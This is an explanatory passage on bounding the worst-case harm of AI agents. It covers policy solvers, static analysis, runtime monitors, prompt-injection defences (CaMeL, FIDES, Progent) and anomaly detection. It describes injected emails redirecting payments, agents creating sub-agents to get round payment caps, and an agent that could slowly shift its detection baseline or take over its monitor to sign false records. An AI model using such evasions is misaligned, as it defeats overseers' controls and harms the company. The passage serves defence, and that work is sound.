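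Someone could also assume that two services are compromised at once. This takes six calculations for four services and 19,900 for 200, which is still feasible because each is quick. If every service is assumed to be compromised, the worst case will probably be the whole company, which is not very informative, so the number of compromised services to assume is a matter of judgement.

In his work on conspiracy, Snyder calculated the smallest number of subjects that must take part for a right to pass from one node of a graph to another. In some graphs the number is one or two, while in others it grows with the length of the chain. A company with limited time should probably deal first with the paths that need only one compromised service.

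### Solvers for access policies

The worked example has five rules, but a large company may have thousands of access policies, many with exceptions and wildcards. Reading them all by hand is slow and unreliable.

AWS built a tool called Zelkova to analyse the access policies in its cloud. Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. To check whether people outside a company can read some of its stored files, Zelkova builds a formula describing an outside request that the policy allows. If the solver finds such a request, the administrator has an example of the problem. If it proves that none exists, the policy allows no outside request to read those files, including those that nobody thought to test.

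AWS also created Cedar, an open-source policy language that makes this kind of analysis easier. Cedar has no loops, and developers can declare what types of users, actions and resources exist. A solver can then compare two versions of a policy and find any request that the new version allows and the old one denied. Somebody changing an agent's permissions can use this to make sure they haven't accidentally added any.

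These tools analyse individual decisions about access. A solver might prove that the assistant can write to the shared folder and nowhere else, but it would not show that the nightly job runs scripts from that folder, because that depends on the job's code. A reachability calculation still has to combine the solver's results with rules about what each program does.

### Static analysis of agent programs

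Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, can help find these rules. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes AgentSecGraph, a tool that looks for sensitive operations in an agent's code, such as running a command or writing a file, and traces the values they use back towards their source.

Cui gives three examples of a tool that runs a command. One runs text from the agent directly, another runs a fixed command instead, and the third checks the agent's text against a list of allowed commands. A search for command execution alone would rate all three equally dangerous.

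Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 37,542 source files from 67 public code repositories for language-model agents. A single run on a laptop took 50.8 minutes and found 23,866 sensitive operations. The tool found evidence that an input could influence 41% of them, and signs of a safeguard for 13%. These figures don't show how many of the programs are vulnerable. Cui reproduced 22 behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure. For the other 20, safeguards or other restrictions prevented a finding of vulnerability under the tested conditions.

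AgentSecGraph can miss a great deal. It examines code locally, so it may lose track of a value that passes through several parts of a program, or fail to detect that two names refer to the same data. It can also miss tools that a program adds while running. It found evidence of an input's influence for 84% of operations that write files, but for under 2% of those that control a browser.

The run recovered no evidence about privileges. AgentSecGraph might therefore show that the accounts assistant can write a script, but not that an administrator's job will run it. The paper is also an unreviewed preprint. The tool looks useful for finding things to investigate, and Cui does not present it as a way to prove a program is safe.

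Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for agent loops with no effective limit. One program they found requests a plan from a model and tries to interpret the response. If it can't, it repeats the request, however many times it has already done so. Such a program can run up a large bill without an attacker or any unusual permissions.

Their tool, IAL-Scan, works in four stages:

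1. It translates programs written with eight different agent frameworks into a common description of their loops, model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits.
2. It builds a graph of how these can follow one another, including connections that the framework creates, such as one agent handing work to another.
3. It finds cycles that can repeat a costly action or keep adding to stored data, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.
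4. A language model removes the cases that look harmless.

The third stage requires more than a limit somewhere in the code. If an inner agent may take at most ten turns but an outer loop can restart it indefinitely, the limit of ten doesn't bound the total. IAL-Scan also doesn't count a loop as bounded just because the model's output can end it.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 repositories. The first three stages found 340 possible failures, and the language model cut these to 74. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. All but three could run up model usage costs. Hou and colleagues also checked alerts from two other methods and found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed, so it found at most 91% of the real failures, and less if all three methods missed others.

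The language model made the results less consistent. The first three stages produced the same 340 cases each time, but over three runs the model kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept only 41.

The filter is very useful for finding bugs because it saves people from reviewing hundreds of false alarms. It is less suitable for computing a worst-case bound, because wrongly discarding one case can make the bound unsound. A limit on the total number of model and tool calls, enforced outside the program, would be safer and would also cover any loops the analysis missed.

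### What makes an agent tractable

Four conditions make a useful worst case much easier to compute:

- The agent's tools have typed arguments and known effects. The payment tool takes an amount and an account number, and all it can do is send that amount to that account.
- The agent's authority can't grow unseen. The rules cover every way in which it could gain access, and anything it creates has no more authority than the agent could give it.
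- The harm is visible in the state of the surrounding systems. A bank balance shows how much money has gone, but nothing in the email system shows whether a message has misled a customer.
- Numeric caps limit any harm that can repeat, and they apply to the total.

If some of these fail, a bound may still be computable, but it will often be too high to help. Three common features of agents cause this problem.

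A shell, which runs text commands on a computer, takes a single argument, which can be any program. An agent could use it to read saved passwords, change other software or leave a program running after its session ends. The analyst can't list every possible effect, and so has to assume that the agent can do anything the shell's user account allows.

A browser is difficult to bound because most of its effects depend on other people's websites. Clicking "Confirm" might book a room or close an account, and the site's owner can change what the button does at any time. If the browser has saved logins, the agent can also do whatever those accounts allow. None of this appears in a description of the browser tool, which may list only clicking, typing and opening pages.

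An agent can get around a cap by creating other agents. If the payment service allows each agent five payments an hour, an assistant that creates 19 others can send £500,000 an hour through the group. The company can prevent this by applying one limit to all of them together. The worst case is harder to compute if the platform gives new agents tools or logins that their creator didn't have. The take-grant result then no longer applies, because a new agent may connect parts of the system that were separate. If the rules are flexible enough and there is no limit on the number of agents, the problem may be as hard as the one Harrison and colleagues proved undecidable.

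The analyst can still bound the sandbox by assuming that the agent can do anything inside it. The starting list then consists of every credential in the sandbox and every connection out of it, and the same three-step calculation shows what the agent could reach from there.

Suppose a coding agent has a shell in a sandbox that contains one project folder and no saved logins. The only network connection is to a server that supplies software packages. The starting list has two entries: changing anything in the folder and sending anything to the package server. The analyst still needs to know who will run the code in the folder, and with what rights. They should also repeat the calculation assuming the package server is compromised. If that server can connect to the rest of the internet, the analyst has to assume that the agent can too.

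## Agent designs that keep the worst case small

A company can reduce an agent's worst case by fixing the systems around it, such as the nightly job, or by building the agent differently. Most of the designs below use ordinary software between the model and its tools to decide which calls go through. OpenAI advises companies that such controls "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned". Some of these designs don't meet that standard, because their developers were mainly trying to stop prompt injection.

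### What a runtime check can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch another program's steps and stop that program. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what it will do next or what it would have done with different data.

He proved that the monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules saying that some bad thing never happens. A safety property meets three conditions:

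- It judges each run of the program separately, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

A limit of five payments an hour is a safety property because the sixth payment would break it, and the monitor can block that payment. A requirement that the assistant eventually pay every genuine invoice is not a safety property, because however long the assistant has delayed, it might still pay later. So a monitor can prevent harmful actions, but it can't make the assistant do its job.

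The monitor can't even enforce every safety property. For example, if the assistant must respond to every fraud alert within ten minutes, the monitor can't prevent a violation by stopping the assistant, because the ten minutes will still run out.

In an agent, the check usually blocks a single call and lets the model try something else. Schneider found that blocking calls this way doesn't make more rules enforceable, although monitors that can insert their own actions can enforce somewhat more.

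Rules about influence fail the first condition. Suppose the company doesn't want suppliers' emails to affect whom the assistant pays. To check this, we'd have to know whom the assistant would have paid if an email had been different, and a single run doesn't show that.

A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that makes the influence impossible. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send any message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read one. This rule prevents the program from sending out what it read, but it also blocks any harmless messages after the read. Like Anderson's reference monitor, this monitor has to be tamper-proof and cover every way of sending a message.

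### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies similar reasoning to prompt injection. Unless a person or some other reliable check supervises the agent, it should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes input that an attacker might have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

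An attacker who wants to steal data through an agent needs all three. In Meta's example, an attacker uses a spam message to instruct an email assistant to forward the user's inbox. The developer could limit the assistant to mail from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. An agent's configuration can also change during a session. For instance, the agent could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

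The accounts assistant has all three properties, since it reads strangers' email, looks things up in the ledger and makes payments. The company could split it into one agent that reads email and another that pays, but anything the first agent passes to the second could still contain an attacker's instructions.

Following the rule doesn't necessarily make the worst case small. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change live production systems but reads only data from approved authors. This agent satisfies the rule, but its mistakes might destroy those systems. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

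### Separating reading from acting

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six more detailed ways to build an agent. All six are meant to ensure that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the text can't trigger any action with harmful consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still manage |
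|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, unless an action on the list is itself dangerous |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Changing what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Getting a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
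| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupting the values that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Changing what goes into a call |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its reply | Influencing the action that the model chose before the deletion |

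One of their examples is an agent that searches a set of files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. In a careless design, instructions in a malicious file could make the agent collect other files and send them to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get the malicious file sent to the accounts department, but could have done that with a fake invoice.

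These patterns all limit what people can use the agent for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limit because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences depend on current language models.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is an example of code-then-execute. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe its main parts, which work together like this:

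1. A planning model receives the user's request, before any outside data, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. CaMeL runs the program, which calls the agent's tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as the amount on an invoice, it sends the text to a second model. This model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.
4. CaMeL attaches a record to each value, showing where it came from and who may have access to it.
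5. Before each tool call, a policy for that tool checks these records and allows or blocks the call.

An injected instruction therefore can't add a step to the plan, and a tool can't receive a value that its policy excludes. Suppose a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the schedule the boss receives.

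CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if the user pastes in an attacker's text, it goes straight to the planning model. CaMeL also doesn't inspect the agent's final answer. If a document contains an instruction to forward a file, the agent could repeat the instruction in its summary, and the user might follow it.

CaMeL can also leak information indirectly. If a program requests a web page once for every unit of a secret number, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the requests. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, suggest limiting such loops. They also want a machine-checked proof that CaMeL's software prevents leaks, which did not exist when they wrote.

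Fixing the plan early makes some jobs impossible. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. An agent like this can't simply open a to-do list and carry out the tasks it finds there.

Somebody also has to write a policy for every tool. Tallam and Miller expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. A mistake in one policy can make the bound wrong, as can a missing path in a reachability calculation.

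### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model look at results and change its plan, but tracks what the model has seen. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality label lists who may read it.

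When FIDES combines data, it gives the result a label at least as strict as the label on each original. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data, which Costa and colleagues write as T ⊔ U = U. If Ana, Ben and Cal may read one document, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

FIDES also over-approximates when it labels text that a model produces. If any text in the prompt is untrusted, FIDES labels the model's output untrusted, even if the untrusted text had no effect on it.

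FIDES compares the labels with a policy before each tool call. There are two basic policies:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision to act and the arguments that matter are trusted.
- The agent may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

On their own, these would be almost as restrictive as Schneider's rule about files and messages. After reading one email, the accounts assistant couldn't pay anybody. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives only a variable's name and can pass it to another tool without reading the contents.

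The planning model can also query a quarantined model, which has no tools, about a variable and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, too little for an injected instruction, so a policy may let the planning model act after reading it. If the planning model reads the whole variable instead, everything it does afterwards is untrusted.

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that no tool call copies a secret into a public place. More precisely, if two versions of the stored data differ only in their secrets, carrying out any fixed sequence of tool calls on each version must leave the same public data.

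The property doesn't cover information leaked by the agent's choice of calls. If the agent emails a client only when a secret figure is above £1 million, anyone who sees the email learns something about the figure. Timing can leak information too. Costa and colleagues considered ruling out these indirect leaks, but this would essentially forbid the agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

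FIDES also assumes that the labels are right and that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. Jin and colleagues list tool poisoning, where an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, among the threats to agents. FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted, so its labels wouldn't stop such an attack.

### The accounts assistant with FIDES

Suppose the company rebuilds the accounts assistant with FIDES. It labels suppliers' email untrusted and the ledger, which only staff can edit, trusted. The decision to pay, the amount and the account number must all be trusted, except that a yes-or-no answer about an email may influence the decision. When someone asks the assistant to pay the new invoices, it could proceed as follows:

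1. The planning model asks the ledger for all unpaid invoices. It receives invoice numbers, amounts and the suppliers' registered bank accounts, all trusted.
2. It calls the email tool. FIDES puts the messages into variables, so the planning model doesn't read them.
3. For each invoice in the ledger, it asks the quarantined model whether any message contains a matching invoice.
4. If the answer is yes, it pays the ledger's amount to the ledger's account.

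In the earlier example, an email tells the assistant to send £4,900 to a new account. The planning model never receives that email. The quarantined model does, and might follow the instruction, but it can only output yes or no. At worst, the attacker gets the company to pay a genuine supplier early, or stops a genuine payment.

The order of the steps matters. If the assistant took an invoice number from an email and then looked it up in the ledger, FIDES would label the result untrusted, because an attacker could have influenced which entry came back, and it would block the payment. The assistant also can't act on a supplier's message about new bank details. A person would have to handle that, which the company might prefer anyway.

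The worst case is still £600,000 over 24 hours. FIDES trusts the planning model, so if that model makes a bad mistake or pursues aims of its own, it could invent an account number and send £5,000 there five times an hour, and FIDES would label the payments trusted.

To lower the figure, the company has to change the payment tool. The new tool could accept only an invoice number, look up the amount and the account itself, and refuse to pay any invoice twice. If the ledger lists £40,000 of unpaid invoices and staff add no more that day, the tool can pay out at most £40,000 that day, whatever the planning model does.

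The shared folder remains a problem because the nightly program that loads bank details from it doesn't use FIDES's labels. If the assistant can still edit that spreadsheet, the £40,000 might go to the wrong accounts.

### Progent

Progent controls which calls an agent may make, without tracking where its data came from. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use policies made up of rules that each allow or forbid calls to one tool with certain arguments. For example, a rule might allow messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, only if the recipient is Alice. A forbid rule overrides an allow rule, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. It works in four steps:

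1. Before the agent reads any outside data, a language model writes a policy based on the user's request.
2. Progent checks every tool call against the policy.
3. After a call, the language model may use the result to propose a new policy.
4. A solver checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If it doesn't, Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

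Progent replaces a policy automatically only if the new policy allows no calls that the old one blocked, so the agent's permissions cannot grow between approvals. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows the agent only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent Slack messages, so the language model proposes adding the tools for this, and the change needs approval. One of the Slack messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt. Even if the message also tricks the model that writes policies into proposing permission to send email, that change still needs approval.

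Progent's enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's model behaving well, which brings it closer to a worst-case bound than CaMeL or FIDES. Its weak point is the initial policy, because a language model writes it. The solver can prove that a new policy is no wider than the old one, but it can't check whether the old one was too wide. A company can reduce this risk by setting fixed rules that generated policies can't override, such as a ban on payments to accounts outside an approved list.

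### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks and 36 goals for an attacker, who hides instructions in data that the agent reads. Researchers measure how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent without label checks. AgentDojo recorded three against FIDES with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues examined these by hand and concluded that none was a real success. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because the planning model could open an untrusted variable and act on it.

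The zero is less impressive because Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. A real company would have to work out which fields an attacker could write to, and might miss some.

The ordinary agent also resisted every attack when it had the same checks. What FIDES adds is usefulness, as the percentages of tasks completed without an attack show:

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
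|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES still completed only about half of the banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking failures were by design, since those tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. In other cases, GPT-4o confused variable names or made a call it didn't need.

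A better model helped considerably. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent when using GPT-4o, and 16 points more when using o1, a reasoning model. Both models are now old, so a current one would probably lose less.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent, also tested with GPT-4o, cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in the tasks completed. The initial policy alone cut it to 2.5%. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones.

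In these tests, Shi and colleagues had Progent automatically approve every request for wider permissions, to represent a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore contributed nothing to the 1.0%, which reflects how well the language model wrote and updated the policies. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every request to widen it, no attacks succeeded.

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks, though this figure may not reflect later revisions. They say using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. At the speeds they quote for GPT-4, checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds. FIDES also needs extra calls to its quarantined model, and Costa and colleagues had not tried to make it fast.

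These results come from different tests, so they don't show which design is best. Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL and FIDES reduce the number of completed tasks by up to 30%. Muruaga's restrictions caused a much smaller loss on the same benchmark, but his system doesn't track data. There seem to be no independent replications of the 2025 results.

### Approval requests

When one of these systems blocks something the user wants, the usual remedy is to ask a person to approve it. If this happens often, people stop reading the requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and Meta notes that a design that follows its rule can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning. A worst-case bound should therefore assume that the person approves every request, as it would if the reviewer were an AI model.

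Kolluri and colleagues argue that the main benefit of systems like FIDES is that they ask people for approval less often, and that this benefit did not show up in earlier comparisons. In those comparisons, the protected agent got no help from people, while the unprotected agent could do anything without asking. In practice, many products ask for approval before consequential actions because their developers don't trust the model to act alone.

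They therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals per task. Setting *k* to zero gives the figure that earlier work reported for protected agents, and removing the limit gives the figure for unprotected ones. On AgentDojo, adding label checks to an otherwise ordinary agent cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

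Prudentia, a successor to FIDES, gives the planning model the labels and policies so that it can avoid plans that will need approval. The model must also explain why it needs to open an untrusted variable. Without any approvals, Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. It needed no approvals on a second benchmark, WASP, where the right steps never depend on what the agent reads.

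Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This is convenient, but a user who skims the list and misses a malicious item has still approved it.

The tests didn't examine this risk, because they contained no attacks and assumed that the user would approve every request. They measured how often Prudentia requests approval, but not how well people judge those requests. Six of Prudentia's eight developers had also worked on FIDES, so this isn't an independent replication.

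Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Tallam and Miller suggest stricter approval for higher-stakes actions. An agent could read public information freely, ask for a quick confirmation before moving a file, and need approval through more than one channel before sending money.

### Harm inside the permitted set

An agent can cause harm without breaking any of its rules. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's bank password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions from the planning model because an attacker could have written them. The model treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password. The agent completed the task without breaking any rule about labelled data, but its decision was partly a guess because the model had not read the description.

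Attackers can also work within the permissions a task requires, and Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope. For example, a seller might write a product description that persuades a shopping agent to choose that product over better ones. The agent needs permission to buy something because the user asked it to. A rule can limit the price, but it can't easily detect a bad choice.

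With the new payment tool, the accounts assistant can pay only what the ledger lists. It could still pay an invoice that the company is disputing, or pay all £40,000 on a day when the company needs the cash for wages. The company could have the payment service reject disputed invoices and any payment that would take the account below a minimum balance. None of these checks would catch a false statement in the assistant's summary.

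## How anomaly detection scores behaviour

Payment limits and data labels can't flag a permitted payment as suspicious. An anomaly detector can, if the payment is unusual enough.

### From records to alerts

Most detectors work in five steps:

1. Someone chooses features, which are the measurements that describe behaviour. For the accounts assistant, these might be the time of each payment, its size, and whether the company has paid that account before.
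2. The system learns how often different values occur, usually from weeks or months of records. The result is the baseline.
3. It scores new behaviour by how improbable that behaviour is under the baseline.
4. It compares the score with a threshold.
5. If the score is above the threshold, it sends an alert to an analyst or to software that can stop the agent.

Suppose 2% of the assistant's payments go to new accounts, 1% are above £4,000 and 0.5% happen at night. If these features were independent, the probability of a payment having all three would be 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.005, or one in a million. A common score is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability. This payment would score about 20, while an event that happens half the time would score 1.

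Features are rarely independent, though. New suppliers may well start with a large invoice. If 20% of payments to new accounts are above £4,000, then 0.4% of all payments have both features, which is twenty times the 0.02% we get by multiplying 2% by 1%. A detector that simply multiplies the two rates will raise false alerts whenever the company takes on new suppliers.

The assumed shape of a distribution can matter even more. Suppose the assistant pays out £9,600 on an average day, with a standard deviation of £2,000, and one day it pays out £17,600, which is four standard deviations above the average. If daily totals follow a bell curve, a deviation at least this large in either direction happens about once in 43 years. If we assume nothing about the shape, we can say only that it happens on at most 6.25% of days, or up to 23 days a year. Invoices often bunch at the end of the month, so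 the bell curve could be badly wrong.

### What the features can distinguish

A lower threshold catches more harmful behaviour but also flags more harmless behaviour. *Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse* (Helman and Liepins, 1993) showed that no detector can avoid this trade-off entirely. Helman and Liepins modelled legitimate use and misuse as two random processes, and proved that the difference between their probability distributions limits how accurate a detector can be.

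For example, suppose a detector looks only at the size of each payment, in three bands:

| Size of payment | Share of genuine payments | Share of fraudulent payments |
|---|---|---|
| Under £1,000 | 70% | 10% |
| £1,000 to £4,000 | 25% | 30% |
| Over £4,000 | 5% | 60% |

Flagging every payment over £4,000 catches 60% of frauds but also flags 5% of genuine payments, a gap of 55 percentage points. Lowering the threshold to £1,000 catches 90% of frauds and flags 30% of genuine payments, a gap of 60 points. No detector that uses only these bands can have a wider gap, however much data it learns from. If fraudsters copy the usual amounts, the two columns become identical and payment size no longer helps to distinguish fraud from genuine payments. The company then needs another feature, such as whether the account is new.

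### From user profiles to staff accounts

The textbook chapter *A Historical Perspective* traces automated misuse detection to 1980, when James Anderson suggested that audit records could reveal computer misuse. Anderson had already written the Air Force study that proposed the reference monitor. In 1985, the US Navy funded the research institute SRI to build a prototype called IDES, which combined statistics with fixed rules.

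Denning's model came out of the same work. Each of her profiles described one kind of activity by a user or a group, such as the number of logins in a day, the time between logins or the processor time a program used. The model offered several ways to test a new value against a profile. One measured how many standard deviations the value was from the mean of past values. The chance of a value falling more than four standard deviations from the mean was put at no more than 6.25%, a cautious limit that holds for any distribution.

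Companies now monitor staff accounts in a similar way, with user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). "Entities" include servers and devices, which also have accounts and regular patterns of activity. A UEBA system might compare an accountant's logins and downloads with the accountant's own history and with those of other accountants, then combine the results into a risk score. If someone who normally opens twenty files a day downloads 5,000 at three in the morning, the score rises sharply. This can help to detect stolen passwords and dishonest employees, which a login check can miss because the login is valid.

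### A specification for agents

Sharif (2026) adapts UEBA to AI agents in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's proposal, not a standard. Sharif, who works for the security company CyberSecAI, published the first version in April 2026 and a second in August. The second version expires in February 2027.

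Under Sharif's proposal, the software that runs an agent records each action as an event and signs it. Each event contains a sequence number and a digital fingerprint of the previous event, so deleting an event leaves a visible gap. A signature shows who recorded an event but doesn't guarantee that the record is true. *AEBA*, a promotional post, describes a setup in which the agent's own process observes the agent's behaviour and signs the results. An agent that took control of that process could presumably sign false records.

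The system must compare each agent's behaviour with two baselines, one covering the last 24 hours and one covering the last 90 days. Otherwise, an attacker might change an agent's behaviour so gradually that something harmful eventually looks normal. If the accounts assistant's daily spending grew by 1% a day for 90 days, it would more than double. The last day's spending would be only 1% above the previous day's, but about 50% above the 90-day average.

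The system also compares an agent with a peer group of agents that share its purpose, role or type of deployment. An attacker who slowly shifts one agent's baseline does not shift its peers' baselines. A recognised authority has to sign the list of members, which prevents an agent from claiming to belong to a group with a more permissive baseline.

Each event receives a deviation score between 0 and 1, which combines four parts:

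- event rate: how the agent's current rate of activity compares with the baseline;
- category mix: how far the event's category, such as payment or delegation, departs from what the baseline predicts;
- tool choice: how likely the agent is to choose this tool;
- peer group: how well the event agrees with the behaviour of the agent's peers.

The implementer chooses how much weight each part gets. A score of 1 represents the largest deviation seen while the baseline was being built, so behaviour that deviates far more still can't score above 1.

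Suppose instructions injected into an email get the accounts assistant to pay £4,900 to a new account. The assistant makes payments every day, so the event rate, category and tool are all normal. Only the peer-group part of the score could be high, and only if the peer baseline covers amounts or recipients. Sharif's minimum baseline does not include amounts. It measures how concentrated an agent's payments are among recipients, but one new recipient barely changes that. A company would have to add features to catch this payment.

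In Sharif's own, much more conspicuous example, an e-commerce agent usually makes payments of around $40, sends 95% of them through Stripe, and averages eight events a minute. An injected prompt then makes it attempt 15 payments of $5,000 in 30 seconds, to a new recipient and through a different payment system. The system raises an alert and recommends suspending the agent. If the alert came only at the end of the burst and every payment succeeded, the agent would already have sent $75,000. Sharif gives no weights or threshold for this example and no test results.

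He also acknowledges that the method can't detect behaviour that is "permanently within baseline but intrinsically malicious". If the accounts assistant has paid a fictitious supplier £900 every Friday since its first week, those payments are part of the baseline, and a missed payment would be the anomaly. Sharif therefore recommends checking an agent's model and software before deployment as well.

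### What Google and AWS describe

Google and AWS both document their own anomaly detection services for agents that run on their clouds, but their documentation includes no measured detection or false-positive rates.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Statistical tests and small machine-learning models first flag unusual sessions. A slower, reasoning-based analysis of those sessions then produces verdicts with explanations in ordinary language, and the last layer examines individual tool calls. Only the first layer is clearly anomaly detection, while the second is closer to a model reviewer. Running the slower analysis on relatively few sessions keeps costs down, but a harmful session that looks ordinary may never reach it.

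Google's service analyses logs separately from the running agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it also can't hold back a payment until the analysis finishes. Companies have to apply for access.

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends measuring different behaviour for different agents, because general thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections. For a customer-support agent, a company might count how many emails the agent sends and how often it retrieves several customers' data. For a coding agent, it might count code changes and commands. AWS's monitoring service learns a normal range for each measurement and raises an alarm when a value falls outside it.

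AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* suggests collecting two to four weeks of data to build the baseline, then updating it weekly for agents still in development and monthly or less often for stable ones. If the company never updates the baseline, the system will eventually flag every day as anomalous. But an attacker could use regular updates to shift the baseline gradually, and the AWS advice does not include a second, longer baseline like Sharif's.

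For severe anomalies, AWS recommends that software automatically save the agent's memory and pending operations for investigators, block its credentials and notify any workflows that depend on it. Blocking the credentials prevents anyone from restarting the agent with the same permissions.

AWS aims to isolate an agent within minutes of detection. The accounts assistant can make five payments of £5,000 in seconds, so isolation would probably come too late for the first £25,000 but could prevent later losses. AWS also recommends that more than one person approve restoring the agent, so a false alarm could stop useful work for some time.

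| | Sharif's draft | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline data | 24 hours and 90 days | Not specified | Two to four weeks, then regular updates |
| What the system examines | Event rate, category, tool and peer group | Sessions, then the reasoning and tool calls in unusual ones | Features chosen for each agent |
| Result | An alert, sometimes recommending suspension | A finding for the security team | Human review, or automatic isolation in severe cases |

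### Why most alerts are false

A detector can be right about 99% of harmless sessions and still produce alerts that are nearly all false. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained this with Bayes' theorem. Let *b* be the base rate (the share of all sessions that are harmful), *d* the share of harmful sessions that the detector catches, and *f* the false-positive rate. Then:

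Share of alerts that are true = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful sessions and has a false-positive rate of 1% would raise 9 true alerts a day, and about 1,000 false ones from the 99,990 harmless sessions.

For half the alerts to be true, the detector can raise only 9 false ones a day, so its false-positive rate must fall to 9/99,990, or about 0.009%. Catching more of the harmful sessions hardly helps, because catching all of them would add only one true alert a day.

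| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 9 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 90% |

Axelsson's example was a small network with a couple of dozen users, which produced 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be true. The anomaly detectors whose results he could compare had rates at least ten times higher. But he found only one suitable study of anomaly detectors, so this was weak evidence about the method in general, and it is now decades old.

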